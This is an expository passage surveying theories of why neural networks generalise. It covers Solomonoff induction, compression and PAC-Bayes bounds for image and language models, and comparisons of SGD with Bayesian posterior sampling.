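Ebtekar and colleagues reply that we should measure simplicity relative to what a learner can already look up, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play. They give Solomonoff's computer access to a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the web, and count only the additional bits needed. If the store contains interpreters for all the usual languages, the choice of language matters little.

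They prove that, on any data x, this predictor's log loss exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about x that the rival's code contains and the store does not. For instance, a rival that contained next year's sports results could have a much lower loss, but no short program can create such information. This is a good answer to the question of what an ideal learner should do, since it compares the learner only with methods that somebody could have found.

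The theorem gives less support to the claim that real networks resemble the ideal predictor. It guarantees that the ideal predictor does nearly as well as the network, but the claim requires the network to do nearly as well as the ideal predictor. For a trained model, Ebtekar and colleagues allow the store to contain the model's weights, so a short program can run the model. This strengthens the guarantee but doesn't bring the network any closer to the ideal. They call the evidence from neural networks preliminary.

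### Programs that are short but hard to find

The ideal predictor also has unlimited time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer if he had infinite computation to search for good predictors. For a real network, the time needed to find a pattern can matter more than the length of the program that generates it.

A pseudorandom generator, a standard tool of cryptography, is a short program that stretches a secret seed of perhaps 128 bits into a long string that looks like coin tosses. Suppose the generator and its seed together take 2,000 bits. Solomonoff induction loses at most about 2,000 bits on the output, however long it is, so it eventually predicts almost every bit. Bushnaq's bounded version also does this, because the right program runs quickly, although the learner must try at least 2^128 seeds to find it. If the generator is secure,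 no predictor that runs in a feasible time can do noticeably better than chance, so a network predicting the string will keep losing about one bit per symbol, even after any feasible amount of training on other seeds.

So networks can at best approximate Solomonoff induction on sources whose patterns are quick to find. We cannot identify those sources by their program length, as the comparison between parities and staircase functions also showed.

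## The case that a compression bound is explanation enough

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees, before any data arrive, that a learner will predict well, but only if the learner weighs every program. A simpler theorem applies to a single network after training. If the network fits its training data and compresses to a small file, it will probably do nearly as well on new data from the same source. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this decades-old result already accounts for the behaviour people find most puzzling in deep learning. He writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", in reply to the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper on random labels.

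### Deriving the bound

Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on n independent examples. Its error rate on the examples will probably be close to its true error, meaning its error rate on new data from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise:

chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by t or more ≤ e^(−2nt²).

With 50,000 examples, the chance of a one-point discrepancy is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

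This does not apply directly to a trained network, because training chose the network for doing well on those same examples. Among enough bad classifiers, a few will fit the data by luck. The solution is to allow for the luck of every classifier at once. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that gives each hypothesis h a string of K(h) bits, in which no string begins another, and we give h the prior weight 2^(−K(h)). The weights add to at most one, because 2^(−K(h)) is the chance that a run of fair coin tosses begins with h's string, and a run can begin with only one of the strings.

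Now divide a total failure probability δ among the hypotheses in proportion to their weights. For each h, choose t so that e^(−2nt²) = δ · 2^(−K(h)). The chance that even one hypothesis exceeds its own t is at most the sum of all the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root has these values:

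| Length of h in bits | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound in the last row gives no information. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. The bound here becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, even if the network makes no training errors.

The inequality holds for every hypothesis simultaneously, so it holds for the trained network whether gradient descent, random guessing or a person found its weights. Local search doesn't guarantee beforehand that it will find a good solution, but anyone can check the solution afterwards by measuring the network's training error, compressing the network and putting the error and file size into the formula. A badly chosen code makes the bound loose but not false, provided that the choice doesn't depend on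 the training data.

The bound also separates true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the pictures can recover these labels from a network that fits them, so the network's description must almost always be about that long. This makes its bound vacuous. A network with the same architecture that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description. Theories that count everything a network could fit give the same bound in both cases.

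PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one hypothesis to a distribution Q over hypotheses. If P is the prior, a standard version is

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)],

where both averages are over Q and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose Q is the prior restricted to a region of weight space that holds 2^(−1000) of the prior probability. The divergence is then 1,000 ln 2, the same penalty as for a 1,000-bit hypothesis, even if specifying any single point in the region would take millions of bits. If the region consists of all the weights that fit the data, its prior probability is P(S), the quantity that Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated. The volume view and the compression view therefore lead to closely related bounds.

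### A soft preference instead of a hard limit

Wilson attributes networks' good performance on these bounds to what he calls soft inductive biases. The traditional way to avoid overfitting is to restrict the model, for instance by fitting a quadratic instead of a polynomial with 150 powers of x. Wilson keeps the large polynomial but adds a penalty that doubles with each power, so a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. If the data lie on a line, the model fits a line. If they are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise perfectly. Nobody finds this behavior mysterious in a polynomial, and Zhang and colleagues' image networks behaved the same way.

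In a related test, Wilson fitted three kinds of data with a quadratic and with two polynomials of order 15, one penalised and one not. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others on every problem and at every sample size. He also describes a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, that fits CIFAR10 perfectly when some of the labels are wrong and still predicts new images reasonably well. A model can therefore fit noise without ruining its predictions even if it isn't a neural network and isn't trained with SGD.

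He explains double descent similarly. In double descent, the error on new data falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Beyond that size, every model can fit the data perfectly, so the training loss no longer distinguishes between solutions. Extra parameters increase the share of the volume that simple solutions occupy. Linear models also show double descent.

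Wilson does not claim that researchers understand everything about deep learning. He thinks neural networks are unusual in how well they learn their own measures of similarity, and in a property called mode connectivity. When two networks are trained from different starting points, a simple curve can usually join their solutions. Training loss stays almost at zero along the whole curve, although the networks on it make different predictions. The solutions are therefore less isolated than people once thought.

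### Bounds for image classifiers

An ordinary network's file is far too large to give a useful bound, so researchers have to compress it. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first meaningful guarantees at a practical scale by compressing trained networks with standard engineering methods. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they compressed a network to 358 kilobytes and bounded its error at 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing.

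Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, did better by making the network compressible from the start. They set all its weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. A short seed regenerates θ₀ and P, so the file needs to hold only w, which the researchers round to a few values and compress further. They also count the bits needed to record their choice of settings. The ImageNet file shrank to 46.3 kilobytes, and a network for MNIST digits fitted into 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits.

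| Data | Bound, prior fixed before the data | Bound, prior built from part of the data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

Wilson quotes the 16.6 per cent for CIFAR10 as evidence that the bounds can be surprisingly tight. But the paper it comes from, which he co-wrote, argues that such figures explain little. To get them, the researchers train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it and compute the bound on the rest. Almost all the learning happens before the bound applies, so the result is little more than a test on held-out pictures. The figure relevant to Wilson's argument is 58.2 per cent, which is well below the error rate of random guessing but far above that of a good CIFAR10 network.

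The bounds are more convincing when used to compare cases. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional network and one without convolutions, each with 500,000 weights, on CIFAR10. The convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolution exploits, removed this advantage. Shuffling the labels raised every bound to 100 per cent.

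### Bounds for language models

Text raises two further problems. First, the log loss has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires one. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) mix the model's predictions with a small share α of a uniform guess over the V possible tokens, so the loss on a token cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits. Second, successive words depend on each other, so they treat whole documents as the independent examples, which leaves far fewer examples.

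They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, in a highly compressed form, using a method similar to the one for images. The bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of only 4.35 bits per token on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76, which is useless because it is far worse than guessing. The method therefore gave a meaningful guarantee only for the compressed model, which isn't the one people would want to use.

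*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this difficulty by counting tokens as data points. It replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each example to depend on the earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, even a file of several gigabytes adds only a modest penalty, so rounding each weight to two bits was enough compression to bound Meta's LLaMA2 models. The sizes and penalties below are estimates from two bits per weight and the formula above. The bounds are on the chance that the model's top choice of next token is wrong.

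| Model | Approximate size | Approximate penalty | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 1.75 GB | 6 points | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 3.25 GB | 9 points | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 17.5 GB | 20 points | 58.3% |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 per cent of the time, and these models write good text. A simpler model of word frequencies cannot match such bounds. A Markov chain predicts each token by counting what followed the last few tokens in the training data. On another collection of text, its best bound was 10.5 bits per token, against 7.6 for GPT-2. Using more preceding tokens made the chain's bound worse, because it had to store more counts.

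The token bound covers less than the document bound. It limits the expected loss on a fresh draw of the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, and does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well by memorising the one it saw. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is encouraging, but it rests on only four models.

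Wilson says that the bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger networks have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. The evidence for this is mixed. With whole documents as examples, the bound improved slightly, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million. With individual tokens as examples, it worsened from 7.61 to 10.47 bits between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models tested, and also worsened with size for LLaMA2. Wilson cites newer support from Finzi and colleagues, whose 2025 work uses a different method to bound models with billions of weights and, he reports, describes how loss falls with scale.

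### Why the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule this out

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general-purpose learner. They show that no bias is better than another when averaged over all possible targets, which generalises the earlier point about functions of seven bits. Engineers often concluded that each field needs its own specialised model.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues in reply that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all labellings. Nearly all labellings are noise. Of the possible ways to label 50,000 objects yes or no, fewer than one in 2^1000 can be compressed by more than 1,000 bits. A learner that prefers compressible answers can do well on all the structured problems and do worse only on noise, which nobody needs to predict.

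They argue that networks have this bias and that it extends across fields. According to Wilson, they show that even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, have a useful bias for tabular data. Language models assign higher probability to simple number sequences, even with random starting weights. Wilson sees the same pattern in the history of machine learning, where transformers have replaced separate designs for images, text and tables.

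This is a good answer to the theorems, whose assumptions do not hold in the real world. But it does not imply that networks can learn every compressible pattern. Parity has a very short program, and SGD fails to learn it. The compression bound still holds for parity, because a network that never fits the data has a high training error, but the bound does not help predict which patterns training will fit.

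### How much of the error the bounds account for

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, object that a tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation. They decomposed the 2022 image bounds and found that the compressed networks made many errors on their own training data. As the training set grew, this training error rose towards the error on new data, while the complexity term stayed almost flat. The bounds were therefore close to the true error largely because the compressed networks fitted their training data badly.

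The ImageNet figures support the same conclusion. For 46.3 kilobytes and about 1.28 million pictures, the formula gives a gap of about 32 points between training error and the bound, so a bound of 93.5 per cent implies that the compressed network got more than half its training pictures wrong. Zhou and colleagues had said that a 30-kilobyte network with 90 per cent training accuracy would give a sharp bound. The formula bounds that network's error at about 36 per cent, close to the 30 per cent error they assumed on new pictures. Lotfi and colleagues came near that size, but with far lower training accuracy.

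Wilson answers that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that the newest bounds for language models do not need such drastic compression. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since two-bit LLaMA2 models are usable. But the objection seems right for ImageNet, where compression explains part of the network's success and leaves a large part unexplained.

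Zhang and Louis keep PAC-Bayes but recommend a version based on P(S), the chance that random weights fit the data. This bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in error as the training set grew, whereas a widely used bound based on the final weights gave nearly the same values for all three datasets. But P(S) does not depend on the training method, so it cannot explain differences between optimisers, and the approximation used to compute it leaves out feature learning.

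### Why training finds something compressible

The bound shows that if training returns a network that fits the data and compresses well, the network will generalise. It does not explain why training returns such a network. A lookup table for the same data also has zero training error, but the theorem gives it a vacuous bound. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the converse does not hold, since a network that nobody can compress may still predict well.

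Wilson fills the gap with the volume argument. He thinks compressible solutions occupy far more volume than the others, so an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to miss them. Supporting evidence comes from Lotfi and colleagues, who obtained nearly the same CIFAR10 bound with SGD (74.7 per cent) as with full-batch gradient descent (75.3 per cent). This suggests that the noise in SGD is not essential, but both methods follow the gradient from a random start. Liu and colleagues showed that the start matters. When training began from a network that had memorised random labels, plain SGD stayed near a bad solution, with no adversarial change to its steps.

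Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly. He can therefore be right that no new theory of generalisation is necessary while the original puzzle about local search remains. The bound replaces the question of why training finds a network that predicts well with the question of why it finds a compressible one, which is easier to investigate with measurements but still needs an answer.

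### New data from a different source

All these bounds concern data from the same source as the training examples. Bounds on the error of the hundred copies of BERT could hardly have distinguished them on sentences like those in training, yet the copies differed widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped. A shortcut that works throughout the training data can be at least as compressible as the correct rule.

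Lotfi and colleagues leave generalisation beyond the training distribution to future work. They suggest that a preference for simplicity may help explain it, since language models can handle tables and images that look nothing like their training text. Wilson adds that a network trained on one problem can yield a meaningful bound on another, even one with a different kind of data. Computing that bound still requires labelled examples from the new problem, so it can certify transfer only after it has worked.

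## Does training return what exact Bayesian inference would return?

If training drew networks at random from the Bayesian posterior, the arguments about volume would apply directly to trained networks, and the optimiser's path would have no additional effect. A noisy form of gradient descent provably samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. No such proof exists for ordinary training, so researchers have measured how its results differ from those of Bayesian inference, mostly on small networks or small training sets.

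### Noisy gradient descent samples from the posterior

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds weight decay and random noise to gradient descent. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, write the update as

θ ← θ − η[γθ + ∇L(θ)] + √(2Tη) ξ.

Here θ is the list of weights, η is the step size, γ is the strength of the weight decay, and L is the training loss summed over all the examples. The last term is the noise. ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight at each step, and T, the temperature, sets its strength. If the steps are very small and the run is very long, the probability of finding the weights at θ settles to

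p(θ) ∝ exp(−[L(θ) + ½γ‖θ‖²]/T).

The proof is short for a single weight. Let U(θ) be the loss plus the penalty ½γθ², and let p(θ) be the density of many training runs at θ. Gradient descent moves runs toward lower U, which gives a flow of −U′p. Noise spreads them from denser regions to sparser ones, which gives a flow of −Tp′. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel, so p′/p = −U′/T, and the solution is p ∝ e^(−U/T).

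When T = 1 and the loss L is half the summed squared error, this distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior over weights for Gaussian output noise with unit variance. The factor e^(−L) is the likelihood, and the weight decay gives a Gaussian prior with variance 1/γ.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the probability of such a run ending near a given minimum is proportional to the total posterior probability in the basin around it. With one weight, this total is roughly proportional to e^(−U/T)/√h, where h is the curvature at the minimum. If two equally deep minima have curvatures 1 and 100, the run is therefore about ten times as likely to end near the flatter one. The paper uses this to explain why a single random draw from the posterior often predicts better than the point with the lowest loss.

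### Why ordinary training is different

SGD also has noise, but it comes from the choice of examples in each batch and is stronger in some directions than others. For this reason, *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which uses Langevin dynamics to study trained networks, calls the method a "naive approximation" of SGD. For example, if a linear model's training inputs are all multiples of (1, 2), batch noise never moves the weights along (2, −1), but Langevin noise does at every step.

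Mandt, Hoffman and Blei made an early attempt to connect SGD to Bayesian inference in 2017. They treated SGD with a constant step size as a noisy process around a single minimum and worked out which step size brings its distribution closest to the posterior there. Their analysis is useful for approximate inference, but it doesn't show which minimum a run will reach.

Training also differs from exact inference because a run may not have time to move between basins. If a wide minimum has curvature 1 and a narrow one has curvature 100 and is deeper by 0.1, the posterior probability of the wide basin is 10e^(−0.1/T) times that of the narrow one, where T is the noise level. This ratio is about 9 at T = 1 but about 0.0005 at T = 0.01, and as the noise goes to zero, the posterior concentrates entirely in the narrow basin. But if training has no noise from the start, each run stays in the basin where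 it began, so if 90% of runs start in the wide basin, 90% end there.

Lavie and colleagues make the general point that training for infinite time and then taking the noise to zero can give a different answer from training for infinite time without noise. A small amount of noise removes the difference in theory, but often not in practice. If the barrier between the basins in the example has height 1, crossing it at T = 0.01 takes time of order e^100, or about 10^43.

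Lavie and colleagues trained small attention networks to copy a token and compared them with a theory of the posterior. The theory closely matched networks trained with Adam. But for one of the two types of attention, some Adam runs got stuck in poorer minima, and they reported only the runs that reached the global minimum. For that type, the match shows that the theory describes the best solution correctly, but not that a typical run finds it.

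### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two distributions function by function on images, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already made this comparison for one Boolean target with two variants of SGD.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs each learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training digits. Training stopped after the first pass with no training errors. The researchers identified the learned function by its answers on 100 test digits, which allow 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers. They trained the network a million times from different random weights and counted how often each set appeared.

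To estimate the posterior, Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with an infinitely wide one, whose outputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (a Gaussian process), and used the exact formula for conditioning a Gaussian on known values. Suppose the outputs for one training image and one test image each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the training label is +1. Given that label, the test output is Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so it is positive with probability about 91 per cent. Mingard and colleagues conditioned on 10,000 labels and drew 100 test outputs together. They made a million such draws, kept only the sign of each output, and counted the sets of answers as before.

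This works when training uses the squared loss. The logistic loss required a further approximation, and the match with training was somewhat looser.

The two counts agreed closely. For the common functions, they usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10^−30. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The posterior also strongly favoured accurate functions. Typical draws from either distribution had about two errors, although fewer than one in 10^24 of the possible sets of answers has at most three.

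The agreement held for Adam and three other variants of SGD, and for convolutional and recurrent networks. It became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits.

This is the strongest direct evidence for the volume view, though the agreement is less remarkable than the range of probabilities suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a set of 100 answers is close to the product of their individual probabilities. The match therefore seems to mean mainly that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to get the same images wrong. That is still informative, because the Gaussian process involves no gradient descent.

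Their explanation is that functions that occupy a larger volume of weight space also tend to have a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches them. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the path SGD takes can change each function's probability without changing which functions are most likely. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, where the shapes found in nature tend to be ones that many different genetic sequences produce, even though evolution does not sample sequences at random.

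### What "almost" concedes

In their paper's full title, "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost", Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the match is inexact. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so neither would a true sampler's error. With Adam and the logistic loss, however, the average error rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 to 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced it to 2.14 per cent. With the squared loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. Mingard and colleagues regard these as second-order effects, but the error with the logistic loss more than doubled.

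A larger gap appeared when they randomised some of the training labels:

| | True labels, 100 test digits | 20% of labels randomised, 50 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the Gaussian process | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average error of the trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Share of the posterior on functions that both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of training runs on functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

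The last figure exaggerates the disagreement. With an error of 13.4 per cent, a typical network gets about seven of the 50 digits wrong. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven digits, so even two samples from the same distribution would share few functions. But this doesn't explain why the trained networks made more than twice as many errors. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels weaken the posterior's bias towards accurate functions, so other influences on SGD matter more. If so, the posterior is a good guide to training on clean, simple data but a worse one when the labels contain mistakes.

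The infinitely wide network is also an imperfect substitute for the one they trained. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) used Langevin dynamics to sample the posterior of networks with 512 hidden units on sparse parities. Above a certain number of examples, these networks suddenly began to learn which inputs mattered, and their error fell quickly. The infinitely wide network improved only gradually, because its hidden units do not adapt to the data.

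Göring and colleagues trace the sudden improvement to a feedback loop. A neuron that happens to respond to the relevant inputs receives larger updates and becomes more responsive. This reduces the remaining error, which weakens the signal to the other neurons, and weight decay then keeps their weights small. A simplified theory matched the error of the sampled networks across different amounts of data and noise once each input had its own adjustable prior variance.

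So a trained network can differ from the Gaussian process and still match its own posterior. The result also weakens an argument for the optimiser, because the posterior of a finite network includes learned features too, without relying on the path SGD takes.

### Drawing random weights until they fit

The simplest exact test of the volume view is called guess and check, and it needs neither gradients nor Gaussian processes. We keep drawing new random weights for the network until it fits the training data. If the data contain no noise, the first network that fits is an exact draw from the posterior.

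The training sets are tiny because this method needs so many random draws of the weights. The average number of draws is 1/P(S), where P(S) is the chance that random weights fit the training set S. If the network's outputs were coin tosses, fitting 32 examples with two classes would take an average of 2^32 draws, or about 4 billion. A bias towards simple functions reduces this number when the labels follow a simple rule.

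The number of draws that guess and check needs also limits how badly it can overfit. If one random network in a million computes the target function, the search ends after at most a million draws on average. The search is then like choosing among a million hypotheses, each about 20 bits long, so the compression bound applies. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces this argument to separate papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

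Chiang and colleagues ran the test in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and found that random networks with low training loss also predicted new data well. They concluded that SGD's bias plays only a secondary part. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found the same result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. These results support the volume view, and the dependence on architecture rather than loss function locates the cause in how weights map to functions.

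Peleg and Hein reached the opposite conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Pakman and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein used two classes and at most 32 training examples, and that the networks from guess and check generalised worse than those from SGD. Widening the networks helped SGD but not guess and check, and adding layers was harmful overall. Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised their networks and normalised the loss.

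Theory gives some support to both sides. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying its weight matrices together. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, so gradient descent is provably better in this case. It also proves that guess and check generalises better as the number of matrices grows.

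### Counting weight settings at larger sizes

Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of the weight space has a given training loss and a given performance on new data. Pakman and colleagues report that, in many of the models Yang's group studied, most of the low-loss volume performed at least as well on new data as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. These experiments used much more data than guess and check can handle, so Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set might explain the conflict with the guess-and-check results.

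They tested this on image networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, hence 2^75,958 settings. They wanted g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists invented to count the states of a material at each energy:

1. Start with the same guess of g for every pair (A, Q).
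2. Flip a few weights at random. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, so that the walk becomes less likely to return to it.
4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

If g is correct, the walk's lower chance of entering a common pair exactly offsets that pair's larger number of settings. The walk then visits all pairs equally often, so later steps hardly change the relative values of g. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

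Among the settings that fit all the training images, the test accuracies were concentrated around a single value, which is therefore what guess and check would almost certainly return. The table compares this value with gradient training for the smallest network, using all the training images at each step (full batch) or a few at a time (SGD):

| Data | Training images | Random fit | Full batch | SGD |
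|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the volume matters more with more data. That conclusion would also fit the closer match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 digits.

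The figures support the conclusion less firmly than this suggests. Gradient training was more accurate in every comparison, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in eight of the twelve comparisons and grew in the other four. A gap measured in points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. The ratio of their error rates rose for all three networks on MNIST. For one of them, a random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio fell for the smallest network on FashionMNIST.

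With up to 600 images, the accuracy results favour the optimiser view, but they show a trend towards the volume view that is clearer for clothes than for digits. The experiments also depend on binary weights, which gradient descent cannot adjust directly. The training method instead keeps a real number for each weight and uses its sign as the weight, so it follows a different path from ordinary gradient descent.

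### Training without random batches

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR10 with the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise in SGD. With explicit regularisation, the results were comparable to those of SGD. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, full-batch training beat SGD in 16 of 18 settings. Both findings count against the idea that noise is what makes SGD behave like Bayesian inference, because removing it should then have made the results much worse.

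These results are evidence against explanations that rely on batch noise, including the idea that SGD samples the posterior because its noise resembles Langevin noise. The optimiser view as a whole could still hold, because full-batch descent also follows a path. Geiping and colleagues also added a penalty on large gradients, which imitates a known effect of small batches, so they put part of SGD's bias back by hand.

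### Cold posteriors and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the posteriors of two realistic networks, a CIFAR10 image classifier and a film review classifier, as directly as they could, using a method related to Langevin dynamics. They averaged the predictions of many sampled networks, as Bayes' rule requires. At temperature T = 1, which corresponds to the exact posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD, but at temperatures far below 1 they were better.

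Lowering the temperature T sharpens the posterior. If two networks have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, setting T = ½ means squaring these numbers and rescaling them to 0.94 and 0.06. The cold-posterior effect is the observation that sharpening improves the posterior, which suggests that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that this work found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian inference than the Gaussian-process comparisons did.

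Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) checked the sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* This algorithm treats the weights as the position of a frictionless ball on the surface U. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects the simulation's errors. The ball can travel far before each decision, so successive samples are less alike than those of Langevin dynamics. But every step needs the gradient over the full training set, and the researchers used 512 specialised chips to run the algorithm on networks of modest size.

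At T = 1, the sampled networks together predicted new data from the same source better than SGD or an average over separate SGD runs. Lowering the temperature was unnecessary. Izmailov and colleagues found that the cold-posterior effect came largely from data augmentation. Shifted and mirrored copies of a picture are not independent observations, and the usual way of including them in the loss does not give a valid likelihood.

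Laurence Aitchison offered another explanation in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). People who build standard image datasets tend to keep only images that several labelers agree on. If each labeler independently chooses the right label with probability p, the chance that three all choose it is p³. The correct likelihood for such an image is then the cube of the usual one, and a temperature of one third changes the likelihood in the same way. On this account, the cold posterior is closer to the true posterior than the one at T = 1, because the standard model leaves out how the data were selected.

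Averaging the predictions of many networks usually improves them, however the networks were obtained, so it is fairer to compare an average over posterior samples with an average over separate SGD runs than with a single SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues found that the SGD average's predictions differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but were about as close to them as the predictions of standard Langevin sampling were. Mingard and colleagues also found an approximate match between SGD and Bayesian inference, on smaller networks.

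The posterior did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, where SGD was more robust. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The data carry no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. If one neuron receives 100 such pixels through weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise adds 0.5 to each pixel, the neuron's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. Training with weight decay shrinks the same weights to nearly zero, so the noise has little effect.

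Plain gradient descent would leave the weights on the unused pixels at their random starting values, like a draw from the prior. In this case, weight decay without noise protects the network, and exact inference with a Gaussian prior does worse because it correctly leaves those weights as uncertain as they were under the prior.

### Phase changes in data and in training time

The theory of the posterior doesn't require Bayesian inference and training to reach solutions in the same order. The posterior can jump to a more accurate solution as the number of examples grows, whereas a network can make such a jump during training while the data stay fixed.

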